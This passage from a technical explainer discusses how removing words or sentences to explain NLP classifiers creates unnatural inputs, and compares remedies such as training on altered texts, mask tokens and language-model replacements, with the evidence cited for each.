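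They also trained detectors to tell altered texts from intact ones using a language model's representations of them. For most of the models, the detectors did little better than chance when one sentence was missing, but much better when five words were missing. This supports removing whole sentences in such tests, although the detectors could also identify missing sentences from RoBERTa's representations.

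Hase, Xie and Bansal state the objection more carefully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. When a developer removes a word and the output changes, the removal did cause the change, even if the new text is strange. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, and on unfamiliar input the output can depend heavily on chance factors such as the random weights used to start training.

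A hypothetical example is a BERT model trained to judge single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same placeholder, which never appeared in that training. Each word's score is therefore the model's output for the word minus its output for the placeholder, which training did nothing to determine. Training again from a different random start might change all the scores without changing how the model judges real words.

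### Training on altered texts

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on altered texts too, by adding a copy of each training example with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points.

The explanation scores usually got worse. On a question-answering task, the best comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 56 to 32 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is easier to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme with unfamiliar texts, so the high scores had been partly an artefact.

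*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this remedy a requirement. Under its definition, an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of certain changes to the input and the model has trained on inputs changed in that way. Most removal methods fail the second condition when applied to an ordinary classifier.

This does not help a developer who cannot retrain the classifier, and a retrained model may behave differently from the one in use. Retraining this way could also remove the effects the developer is looking for. Training on shuffled texts with their original labels would teach the classifier to ignore word order, and training on drastically shortened copies could teach it to ignore length.

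### More natural replacements

The choice of removal method still matters when the classifier is not retrained. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or blocked attention to the removed tokens. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. In the paper's supplement, they also note that blocking attention, unlike deletion, leaves the position vectors of the other tokens unchanged.

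In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) suggest replacing a word with others that could plausibly appear in its place. A language model supplies the candidates, and the method averages the classifier's outputs over them, weighted by how likely each one is.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that replacing a word with BERT's suggestions and averaging the results improves on deleting the word. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is almost always "hot" again. If the classifier returned 0.9 with "hot" and 0.1 with any other word, the average would be 0.8998, and "hot" would score almost zero despite its large effect. The scores for such predictable words stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer.

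The test had also favoured the new method. Kim and colleagues evaluated it by replacing words with BERT's suggestions, which is close to how the method works. *Double Trouble* reports that replacement did best under that test but worst when the test deleted words instead. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias, because they favour explanations that remove words in the same way as the test.

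Filling the gaps with BERT did help LIME, which removes many words at once. LIME's top words became a better guide to what a newly trained classifier needs, though they did not match human highlights any better. So unnatural input seems to be a minor problem when one word is missing and a larger one when half the words are.

Some tests avoid the problem because both versions of the text are natural. A person might write either "not good, bad" or "not bad, good", and many reviews would still make sense with two sentences swapped. To test length, the developer can pad a short review with ordinary sentences until it is as long as a typical review in the training data.
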